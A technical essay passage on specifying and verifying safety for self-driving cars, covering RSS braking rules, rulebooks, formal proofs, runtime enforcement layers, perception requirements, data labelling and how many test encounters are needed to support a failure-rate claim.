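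A crossing does not move, so v_f is 0. If the car also does not accelerate during the response time, the formula gives the same 19 metres as before. But RSS allows for the possibility that the car is still accelerating when the pedestrian appears, and at 2 m/s² the distance grows to 21 metres.

A car following this rule never hits the car in front, and the proof is short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. Every collision must start from a dangerous situation, and when the situation becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough. The rear car has the response time to react and must then brake by at least a_brake until the danger ends or it stops. It must not start again while the situation is dangerous. The same argument applies to each new dangerous situation, so it covers the whole drive.

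The proof depends on the front car never braking harder than a_front. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h and a_front is 8 m/s², the same as the rear car's braking. The braking distances then cancel out, so the safe gap is only 6.9 metres. If the front car really brakes at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 2.4 metres shorter than assumed in the model, and the rear car hits it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high a_front would be safer, but in the extreme case a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to choose the values.

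They are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but it may still be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent one of them from hitting it. To apply this aim at a crossing, somebody must decide which pedestrian movements a driver should reasonably expect. If a parked van hides the kerb until the car is 10 metres away, the illustrative car can guarantee a stop only at 33 km/h or less. Society must decide whether it should slow down that much for every parked van.

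*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS for stating its rules in equations of motion without formalising them in logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. It supplements RSS with deontic logic, the logic of what an agent must and may do.

### Rulebooks for rules that conflict

Researchers have also translated parts of traffic law into temporal logic. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes examples from the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including rules on following distance and overtaking. It also points out that a real driver cannot always obey every rule at once.

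In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a way to handle such conflicts. Each rule in a rulebook scores every possible outcome, with 0 for compliance and higher scores for worse violations. For a speed limit, the score could be how long the car exceeded it. For collisions with people, it could be the energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still tries to slow down.

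The rulebook then ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double white line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses the line. If the ranking leaves some pairs of rules unordered, two outcomes may not be comparable, and the developers can choose between them.

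Rulebooks permit violations of almost any rule, but software can still be held to a rule-based requirement without exception if the requirement governs the car's choice between outcomes. The requirement is then that the car shall never choose an outcome when the rulebook ranks another available outcome above it.

Chang and colleagues used a dataset of 92 traffic scenarios, in which people had compared pairs of manoeuvres, to test whether their rulebook's fixed ranking matches what people want. The rulebook selected the manoeuvre that people preferred in about 81 percent of comparisons. A typical individual agreed with the group's verdict only slightly more often, about 84 percent of the time. In one scenario, where several pedestrians walked close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to keep a distance above holding course, while most people wanted the car to hold its course.

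The wording of a single rule also affected the verdicts. When Chang and colleagues counted a car as being on the correct side of the road as long as its centre was there, the rulebook's verdict changed in 69 comparisons and agreement fell by about two percentage points. Both wordings are exact, and an engineer comparing them could easily accept either, so exactness alone is weak evidence that a rule is right.

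### Proving that the controller obeys the rule

The strongest way to show that a rule holds is to prove it for every situation the model covers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that there are no collisions in the longitudinal direction (along the lane). It then refines the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof, so the result applies to the code as well as to the equations. Because the proof covers every combination of speed and distance in the model, it supports a much broader claim than any test could.

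The method suits controllers that people can describe in a few equations, but a trained driving model has millions of parameters and no such description. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports, based on expert discussions, that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still infeasible. It therefore recommends adding enforcement while the system runs.

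### Adding an enforcement layer

An enforcement layer lets a trained controller drive but overrides it whenever it is about to break a rule. For the example car, the layer could be a few lines of ordinary code. It reads the speed and the reported distance, calculates 0.5v + v²/16, and commands full braking if the distance has fallen to that value and a pedestrian is in the path. Engineers would have to prove only those few lines correct, and could retrain the controller without repeating the proof.

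The layer has to act before the violation. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between checks, so the layer must intervene at 20.4 metres instead of 19.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to build such a layer, called a shield, automatically from a temporal-logic specification. The shield depends only on the specification, a simplified model of the environment, and the learner's inputs and outputs, so it works however complicated the learner is. Shielding also improved learning in most of the experiments. The main drawback is that somebody must model which actions are unsafe in which situations. The stopping-distance formula does this for the crossing, but a busy junction would need a far more complicated model.

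Runtime assurance is the broader term for supervising an unverified component while it is in use. Its best-known design, the Simplex architecture, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that switches control between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to 2001 and cites later work on aircraft flight control and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers must design a new switching rule for each system.

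These layers also have drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that safety filters, which adjust each command by solving an optimisation problem, can make the system chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. In Simplex, the unverified controller may operate only where engineers have certified that the safe controller could still recover, and a cautious certificate makes that region small. If the example car's layer were always set for a wet road, with braking at 5 m/s², it would take over at 26.2 metres even on dry days.

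Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by letting a mobile robot switch between several safe controllers depending on the context. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and that the design protected a controller trained to imitate examples.

### Building constraints into training

An alternative is to teach the model the rules directly, which most engineers don't do, at least for driving. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) observes that the training objectives of learned planners do not explicitly include traffic regulations. The planners pick up the rules indirectly from examples, or a filter checks their plans afterwards.

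The clearest evidence on what happens without explicit rules comes from a study of recognition, *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). It starts with 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car. Every road user and traffic light in them has a box with labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is, drawn from a set of 41. *ROAD-R* adds 243 constraints on which labels can go together, such as that a traffic light cannot be both red and green. These reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2.2 trillion to about 5 million.

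The final set contains only constraints that the videos' human-made labels always satisfied. It excludes "Pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere. It also excludes the constraint that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some labels mistakenly marked an object as doing both.

They then trained six leading video models in the usual way. A model gives each label a score, and only labels that score above a threshold count. At every threshold they tried from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 percent of predictions broke at least one constraint, and at the strictest threshold 99 percent did. All six models sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green.

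Many of the violations behind the 90 percent figure may be missing labels rather than contradictions, especially at high thresholds. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two constraints, because each box must contain some agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Most of the models' predictions also broke about two constraints. A missing label can still matter for safety, but it is a different fault from a contradiction such as an impossible traffic light.

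Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies. The constrained loss adds a penalty during training for each constraint that a prediction breaks. It uses fuzzy logic, which allows a constraint to be partly satisfied, so the training program can measure small improvements. The constrained output leaves training unchanged and corrects each prediction with a solver, a program that finds the smallest change that satisfies every constraint. The table shows the results for RCGRU, the one of the six models that did best overall with both remedies. Accuracy is frame mean average precision, a standard score out of 100 for finding objects and labelling them correctly.

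| Version of the model | Accuracy | Predictions that break a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.78 | At least 92 percent |
| Best constrained loss | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Corrected output, fewest possible changes | 30.56 | None |
| Corrected output, favouring the more reliable labels | 30.78 | None |
| Constrained loss and corrected output | 31.81 | None |

Training with the constraints made this model slightly more accurate but hardly reduced how often it violated them. The guarantee that predictions satisfy the constraints came entirely from correcting the output, which is an enforcement layer for labels. A corrected prediction satisfies the constraints but can still be wrong. For example, if the model labels a red light both red and green, the solver may remove "red".

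A simpler medical example shows the same weakness. A person's risk of developing diabetes within six years cannot be lower than their risk within five. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of model to predict this risk for each period from one to ten years, using data on people aged 40 or over from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Logistic regression and random forests, two relatively simple methods, broke the rule at least once for around 20 percent of patients. Neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, broke it for over 99 percent. The method with the fewest violations was also the least accurate at predicting five-year risk, so good accuracy did not indicate that a model obeyed the rule.

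This result is less surprising given that the researchers trained a separate model for each period, with nothing connecting the models. The paper says the direct effect on patients is probably limited in this case. More broadly, it recommends writing the requirements before collecting data and using them at every later stage.

Developers can also use rules to train a perception model by scoring the behaviour its outputs lead to. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) connected an object detector to an ordinary controller driving a simulated car, and used violation scores from a rulebook to reward or penalise the detector. Their four rules covered collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress. Without the last two, a detector could avoid collisions by reporting obstacles everywhere. They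 report that the resulting detectors were safer in simulation than the original ones. They assumed that the controller would break no rules if it received perfect information, which a proof about the controller could establish.

### Using language models to write the formulas

Translating hundreds of English requirements into logic takes scarce expertise. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes REACT, a system designed at NASA Ames to speed up this work. A language model first turns an English requirement into several candidates in restricted English, one for each way of reading it. REACT then shows the engineer scenarios that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the engineer accepts or rejects each scenario until one candidate is left. A tool such as FRET translates this candidate into temporal logic. REACT can then check for conflicts with other requirements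 and generate test cases.

The scenario step is the best idea in the proposal. An engineer would immediately reject a scenario in which a car taps its brakes and rolls on towards the pedestrian, whereas the formula that permits it looks harmless. The engineer also doesn't have to trust the language model's reading of the sentence. But the engineer can only choose among the readings the model produces, which may not include the intended one.

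There is little evidence so far that REACT works. In what they call a research idea paper, Mavridou and colleagues follow one requirement through the process, which is that an experimental rover on a path must eventually reach a traffic cone. They do not report how often the translations are correct. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a similar tool for aerospace requirements, but its industrial data are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the full evaluation. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) calls the evidence on language models in requirements engineering generally fragmented. For now, it seems sensible to use language models to draft formulas and leave the decision about meaning to people.

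Another, less obvious weakness of the rover example is that the finished formula is exact, but checking it against a video depends on a learned model. The model compares images with text and scores how closely each frame matches a caption for each condition, such as reaching the cone. A condition counts as true if its score is above 0.4.

### What a proof leaves open

The main objection to all these methods is that, as already noted for rules, a proof doesn't show whether the rule is right or whether its input signals match the world. For example, the braking rule has the form "if a pedestrian is reported, then brake", which is true whenever no pedestrian is reported. A car whose camera never reported anyone would therefore satisfy the rule in every encounter with a pedestrian.

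An enforcement layer doesn't help if it relies on the same camera as the component it checks, which is a reason to give it independent sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating components offers limited protection, because learned components tend to share faults, and it moves runtime assurance into perception.

The rule can also apply to the wrong set of situations. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road outside a marked crossing. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues report that the car did not brake. A rule for marked crossings would not have applied to her, even if it had been proved to always hold.

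Engineers can partly answer the objection by checking the assumptions while the car drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model that check whether the simulated cars move as the model assumes. A similar monitor in the example car could detect that full braking was producing 5 m/s² instead of 8. That would be too late for the current encounter, but the car could drive more slowly afterwards.

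Because the proof shows that the controller obeys the rule, the car can hit a pedestrian only if the rule is wrong, an assumption is false or an input is bad. The formula lists the inputs, and engineers can calculate how much error is tolerable in each. All figures are again illustrative.

| What the rule relies on | Example of an error | Distance at which the car must react |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the crossing | The reading is 0.5 metres too long | 19.5 metres |
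| Speed | The reading is 50 km/h but the true speed is 51 | 19.6 metres |
| Braking force | A wet road allows only 5 m/s² | 26.2 metres |
| Report of a pedestrian | The camera model misses the person | No distance is enough |

A larger threshold handles the first three errors, but it also means braking earlier and more often. The braking rule cannot compensate for the last error, so the camera model needs its own requirement.

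## Writing requirements for what the system must recognise

The braking rule requires the camera model to recognise a pedestrian by the time the car is 19 metres from the crossing. The requirement "recognise pedestrians" doesn't specify this deadline, which pedestrians the model must recognise, in what weather, or how often it may fail, so no test result could show that a model had violated it.

### The seven parts of a testable requirement

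A testable requirement on recognition answers seven questions. The figures for the example car are illustrative.

| Part | Question | Example car |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What must the model report? | Anyone on the crossing or within 3 metres of it, including wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles |
| Distance | How far away may the car be at the latest? | 19 metres |
| Time allowed | How long may the model take once the person is in view? | 0.3 seconds |
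| Conditions | When does the requirement apply? | In the operational design domain, with at least half of the person visible |
| Error type | Which mistake does it limit? | False negatives |
| Tolerated rate | How often may that happen? | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unit of counting | 1 in 100,000 what? | Encounters |

The requirement can be written as one sentence: "In the operational design domain, the camera model shall report any person who is at least half visible and on the crossing or within 3 metres of it, by the time the car is 19 metres away or within 0.3 seconds of the person coming into view, whichever is later, and shall fail to do so in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters."

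The required recognition distance and the time allowed for recognition protect different people. If someone is already on the crossing when the car turns into the street, only the distance matters. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, but every tenth of a second sooner that the model recognises them gives the car another 1.4 metres of braking.

Published results show why a requirement should state distance and conditions. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) reports that the rate at which laser-scanner detectors correctly detected cars stayed roughly level up to 30 metres and then fell. With corrupted data, the rate was lower at every distance. For camera images, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that four recent detectors all lost accuracy steadily as artificial corruption became more severe. A single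 accuracy figure averaged over all distances and weather would hide the poor performance at long range and in bad conditions that concerns safety engineers.

The requirement covers only false negatives. A model that reported a pedestrian in every image would meet it, so false positives need a separate requirement. That requirement also needs a different unit, because an encounter is by definition an approach to an occupied crossing, and false positives happen on empty roads too. It could be written as "at most one false report per 1,000 kilometres".

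### Why the unit of counting matters

Developers usually test a detector on single images, or frames, but a pedestrian is in view for many frames. Suppose the camera takes ten frames during the 0.3 seconds, and the model has a 0.1 probability of missing the pedestrian in each one. If the controller stores each detection, so that one is enough, the system fails to detect the pedestrian only when the model misses them in all ten frames.

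If the errors fully coincide, a model that misses the pedestrian in the first frame also misses the other nine, so the probability of missing all ten is still 0.1. If the errors are independent, the probability is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. The same test result on single frames could therefore mean that the car overlooks someone in one in ten encounters or one in ten billion.

Real errors probably lie in between. The middle row of the table shows a model that always misses 1 percent of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear dark clothing, and misses each of the others in 9.1 percent of frames, independently.

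| How the errors arise | Probability of a miss in one frame | Probability of missing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| They fully coincide | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The model always misses 1 percent of pedestrians | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| They are independent | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

In the middle case, nearly all the failed encounters come from that 1 percent. Making the model perfect for everyone else would cut its frame-level miss rate by 90 percent but leave the car almost as dangerous as before. If the requirement limited failed encounters instead of missed frames, this change would bring the system almost no closer to meeting it.

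Independent errors make false alarms more likely. If one report is enough to trigger braking and the model wrongly reports a person in 1 of 1,000 frames, ten frames with independent errors produce a false alarm about 1 percent of the time. If the errors always occurred in all ten frames together, the rate would be only 0.1 percent.

### Choosing the tolerated rate

The tolerated rate of overlooking people should be based on the harm that would result. If 10,000 cars each have 1,000 encounters with people a year, the fleet has 10 million encounters, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 100 overlooked people a year. Some will avoid being hit by stopping or jumping back, but nobody should rely on that without evidence. Cutting the number to one a year would take a rate of 1 in 10 million. No calculation can show which number is acceptable, but the people who decide can use this one to see how many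 overlooked people they would be accepting.

Allowing fewer misses usually causes more false alarms, and how much that matters depends on how people use the output. For this reason, Berry argues that a specification for an AI consists of measures, criteria for their acceptable values, and the context needed to choose those criteria. The usual measures are recall (the share of the right answers that the program finds) and precision (the share of its answers that are right).

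Berry compares two programs that look for stop signs in images. The first collects training images for the second, which runs in a self-driving vehicle. The first program searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign, and returns 400, of which 190 contain one. Its recall is therefore 95 percent and its precision 47.5 percent. This can be good enough, because people check the results afterwards and have 60 percent fewer images to look through. In the vehicle, nobody has time to check, and a precision of 47.5 percent would mean constant needless stops, with other drivers running into the back of the vehicle. A program can therefore meet the specification for collecting images with scores that would be unacceptable for driving.

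The seven parts fit this account. Error type and unit define the measure, the tolerated rate is the criterion, and the rest is context. Berry would add that deciding whether a program passes still takes judgement, for example when it just misses one threshold and beats all the others. That seems right for collecting training images, but a team that wants to accept a near miss on a safety requirement should have to change the written rate and justify the change.

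Practitioners find performance targets hard to set. One interviewee in the study by Habibullah and colleagues asked whether 99 percent recognition would be good enough, or 100 percent recall with 50 percent precision. Another said that clients sometimes bring clear, precise targets that are impossible to meet with the data they supply.

A team that cannot reach its target rate can lower the car's speed or add sensors. At 30 km/h the example car stops in 8.5 metres, so the model doesn't have to detect the pedestrian until they are much closer and look much larger. One interviewee described running several algorithms in parallel on different sensors, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian and each has to meet only a moderate target. As with the ten frames, this works only to the extent that their errors don't coincide.

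### Human recognition as the standard

Berry also suggests setting the criteria by having people do the same task. Their average recall and precision become the "humanly achievable" levels that the program must match. For stop signs, Berry guesses that both are about 99 percent and says someone should test this.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, turns human performance into requirements that a computer can check. These requirements cover one part of the template, the conditions. Frost, blur and poor light will degrade camera images, and engineers need to know how much of each a model must tolerate. Hu and colleagues set that level at what people can tolerate.

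They measure how much an image has changed on a scale from 0 to 1, using existing formulas for the image quality that people perceive. A change that people cannot see, or that improves the image, counts as 0. They then define two types of requirement:

- Correctness-preservation: within the range of change that does not affect people's accuracy, the model must be at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals.
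- Prediction-preservation: within the range that does not affect people's answers, the model must give the same answer for the changed image as for the original, as often as it does when the change is tiny. Nobody has to label the test images for this one.

To find the ranges, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used a checklist of computer vision hazards to help choose eight kinds of change, including frost, brightness, blur and image compression. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers for the main set of photographs. The limit for each kind of change is the point where people start to do significantly worse. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for consistent answers.

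Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used model, was right on 99.6 percent of the original photographs and 99.1 percent of the frosted ones. On a second set of much smaller, blurrier images, one model's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 94.1 percent with frost. Testing against the second type of requirement also revealed faults that accuracy alone did not show. On compressed images, one model ranked second of seven for accuracy but last for consistency.

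Both types compare a model with itself, so a poor model can pass. In the paper's small worked example, ResNet50 correctly classifies one in three original images and one in three brightened images, which satisfies correctness-preservation. A safety requirement therefore also needs an absolute rate. The limits apply only to the task and the kind of image that people judged. The frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 on the smaller images, and a limit for pedestrians at crossings would require a new experiment.

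A later study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), covers the full continuous range of visible change and finds a larger gap between people and neural networks than earlier tests found, especially for blur. It also identifies kinds of change that affect people in similar ways, so experiments can save effort by testing one kind in place of several. Like Hu's experiments, it covers recognising what an image shows but not locating each object, which the example car must also do.

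### When human performance is the wrong standard

A model can meet a human standard and still miss anyone whom people could not have seen. A careful driver slows down when they cannot see, but a requirement on the camera model cannot cover that behaviour, so the speed limit and the operational design domain have to.

A system that makes errors as often as people do is not necessarily as safe. Berry concludes that a stop-sign recogniser with the same recall and precision as people would cause no more accidents than human drivers. This follows only if the recogniser and the drivers make similar mistakes. A model may miss the same sign every day, in every car that runs it, whereas a driver who overlooks a sign today will probably see it tomorrow.

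For some tasks, human performance is too low a standard. Berry describes a start-up whose software is meant to make life-critical medical decisions that people find difficult because of the volume of data. The aim is perfect recall and precision, or at least better than people achieve. The company had several programs with high precision, but none found more than half of the cases. Because they mostly found different cases, Berry recommended running them all and pooling the results.

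A requirement to match human performance can also be too strict. Hu and colleagues concede that this standard may seem too hard for a model to meet, and a car with radar may not need a camera that sees through frost as well as a person does. There is also no single level of human performance to match. Neither the experiment's participants nor labellers are driving when they judge images, and the participants had a fifth of a second per image while labellers take as long as they like.

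It therefore seems best to use human performance to decide which conditions the model should handle, and to set the tolerated failure rate according to the harm a failure would cause.

### From a lane departure to a model's error rates

Deriving a model's required error rate from a danger to the whole vehicle is the least developed part of the subject. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) survey the available methods in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They consider partial specification the most workable approach, and warn that high recall does not by itself make a system safe. They find no agreed formal definition of robustness and few concrete proposals for traceability, which means showing how each component requirement follows from a requirement on the whole system. York's guidance tells engineers to write such requirements but gives no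 detailed method.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest attaching a "satisfaction argument" to each link, a reasoned explanation of why meeting the lower requirement helps to meet the higher one. With four colleagues they then worked through a case. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, consider a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane at 31 metres per second (112 km/h), using a camera and a model that detects lane markings. These are the main links in their chain:

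| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe part of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception system | Do not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Lane-detection component | Limit position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
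| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared position error below 0.66 |

The unit at the second level is a run of frames, which corresponds to the encounter at the crossing. Other figures in the paper imply about 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

The hardest step is deriving an error rate for single frames from the requirement on a run of frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that errors in neighbouring frames are correlated. Some inputs may make the model fail every time, and they say that developers must eliminate such failures, however improbable they are. For errors that only tend to persist, they assume that the failure rate grows by a factor of 1.05 over time, and they want the probability of 143 errors in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This gives a maximum error rate of 0.027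 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. If errors were independent, the model could be wrong in 86 percent of frames and still meet the same target.

They leave the full derivation to later work, but multiplying 143 probabilities, starting at 0.027 and each 5 percent larger than the one before, reproduces their result. After about 75 frames the values exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Capping them at 1 would relax the limit to about 0.24. If they calculated it this way, the limit of 0.027 is much stricter than their assumption requires.

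They then set the accuracy requirement at 0.889 instead of 0.973, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of offline validation. This allows about four times as many errors, and they give no calculation connecting the two figures. Their limits for recall and precision still use 0.027, the error rate that corresponds to 0.973. Those limits also use 0.798 as the maximum share of frames without a detection, which is the value for a run of 94 frames if frames are independent. The position requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 square metres, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception system may tolerate.

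The case study is still useful, partly because it gives the reasoning behind its final accuracy of 0.889, so readers can find these weak links.

Its format for component requirements is also the published format most similar to the seven-part template. It has fields for context, condition, metric, acceptance criterion, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence, which is how sure the evidence must make us. The seven-part template leaves out confidence because confidence concerns the test more than the model.

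Shahbeigi and colleagues start with one small part of the operational design domain, such as sunny weather, and add others, such as rain, until the parts cover the whole domain. Each requirement on the model lists the parts to which it applies. They also record factors that should not affect the model, such as air temperature, as excluded, so a reviewer can see that these factors were not overlooked.

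### Requirements on data and labels

A model learns what its training data show, so a requirement on recognition leads to requirements on data. The York survey lists four criteria from earlier York guidance: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the example car they might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

| Criterion | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | All images come from the camera type fitted to the car, at marked crossings in towns |
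| Completeness | Adults, children and wheelchair users each appear in at least 500 encounters by day and 500 under street lighting, on both dry and wet roads |
| Accuracy | Labellers overlook at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians |
| Balance | Children appear in at least 10 percent of encounters |

Such numbers are hard to justify. A participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study could work out roughly how accurate a driving function had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software uses them. Another asked what it would mean to have covered enough children. Engineers could count them by their size in the image or by their surroundings, but neither count shows whether the children are varied enough. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, a longer report by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues on the same interviews, adds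 that developers' usual working methods lack suitable ways of managing data quality.

Labelling instructions are requirements too. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about these instructions. Gaps in the coverage of unusual cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. For example, it was unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One participant warned that labellers may interpret even a seemingly exact instruction differently, such as one to mark only the visible part of an object.

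Adding detail to labelling instructions doesn't necessarily help. One participant thought it contradictory to want instructions that are both concise and complete. Another, quoted in the same team's *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), objected to making labellers read 140 pages. Money and time also affect labelling. Participants described labellers skipping unusual cases to meet quotas, and a cut in manual checks from 10 to 5 percent.

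The interviewees' most practical recommendation is to give the instructions version numbers and record which version each batch of labels followed. If a committee later rules that construction workers are pedestrians, the team knows which images to relabel. They also recommend testing instructions on labellers before using them, and recording unusual cases and how experts resolved them.

The second paper sorts labelling errors into 18 types under completeness, accuracy and consistency. Four industry experts reviewed the list and found it useful, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers already use. The paper appears to use the same interviews as the first, so it does not independently confirm the first paper's findings. Both papers report what practitioners believe about the effects of bad labels, but did not measure them.

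One interviewee advised against drawing bounding boxes too small, because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. A requirement on labels can account for this by allowing less error when a box's edge falls inside the object than when it falls outside.

Checking labels is difficult because the same person may label the same item differently on different occasions. The York survey cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81 percent of their earlier labels. The figure should be higher for street images, because a pedestrian is easier to identify than the category of a web page, but a team can repeat the experiment with its own labellers with little effort.

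Labels for testing have to be more accurate than labels for training. Suppose labellers overlook 1 in 200 pedestrians, mostly people who are hard to see, and the model misses the same people. The test then records no error for any of them, so it cannot support a claim of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters, however many images it contains. To verify a rate that low, testers need a source of truth other than people labelling the same images, such as a separate roadside sensor or staged encounters in which they know where everyone is standing.

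## Testing whether recognition is reliable enough

A requirement on recognition limits how often the model may miss someone, but testers can observe only a limited number of encounters. Suppose the error budget, which divides the tolerated rate of dangerous failures among the parts of the system, allows the example car's camera model to miss someone in 6 of every 100,000 encounters. All figures for the car are illustrative.

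### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the model misses someone in any one encounter with probability p, and that encounters are independent, so a miss in one makes a miss in another neither more nor less likely. The probability of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a model that exceeds the limit to have little chance of passing. If they accept a 5 percent chance, they need:

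(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For p = 6 in 100,000, that is about 50,000 encounters without a miss. The limit of 1 in 100,000 used earlier would require about 300,000.

Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence, which means that a model at the limit, or worse, would pass such a test at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit.

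The formula also works in reverse, showing what claim a finished test supports. *Physical AI* (2026), which credits the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates that a robot with 20 successes and no failures could still fail up to about 14 percent of the time. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the formula to 604 software runs without a failure and gets an upper limit of about 0.5 percent on the failure rate. It restricts this claim to cases like the ones it tested, as every user of the formula should.

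If the model misses one person, a larger test can still support the same claim. The probability of at most one miss is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 0.05 at about 79,000 encounters. But the team has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If it plans to stop at 50,000 encounters after no misses and continue to 79,000 after one, a model exactly at the limit has two chances to pass and does so 7.6 percent of the time. If engineers retrain the model to fix the miss, they must restart the count because they have a new model.

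These tests can also fail good models. A model that misses people at half the permitted rate has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 50,000 encounters without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for a test that limits both the chance of failing a good model and the chance of passing a bad one. If each chance is set at 5 percent and the good model misses people at half the permitted rate, the test needs about 526,000 encounters. If a team can run only 50,000, its model would have to miss people at about 1/28 of the permitted rate to have a 90 percent chance of passing.

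Even so, counting missed encounters takes much less driving than counting deaths. *CUBICS* (2026) describes demonstrating safety by mileage alone as infeasible for rare catastrophic events. A test car that meets 20 occupied crossings an hour would reach 50,000 encounters in 2,500 hours, which a manufacturer with a small fleet could manage.

### What breaks the calculation

Camera frames are not independent trials. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a test in which glare made a detector miss a pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames, although the person was clearly visible before and after the car turned. Those 12 misses are one failure, and successes come in runs too, so counting each frame as a trial makes a test look much larger than it is. At ten frames a second, 50,000 frames are 83 minutes of video.

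Encounters can also be correlated. Suppose testers record 100 encounters at each of 500 crossings, and if the model fails at a crossing, perhaps because of a confusing background, it fails there every time. The 50,000 encounters then contain no more information than 500 independent ones, and they support no limit lower than 6 in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume independent trials in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, but say that independence is at best approximate for successive decisions in a car. For robots that track people, *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) recommends calculating the uncertainty of an error rate over blocks of time and reporting how many dangerous events the system missed entirely. For the car, testers could use one crossing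 on one day as the block.

Reusing a test set also makes its results less reliable. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model, all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is 64 percent. The results are less independent when the images are the same each time, but engineers may then be tempted to look at the failures and add similar images to the training data. The next version then does better on those images, but perhaps not on others. A team can avoid this by keeping the final test data away from the developers and using them only once.

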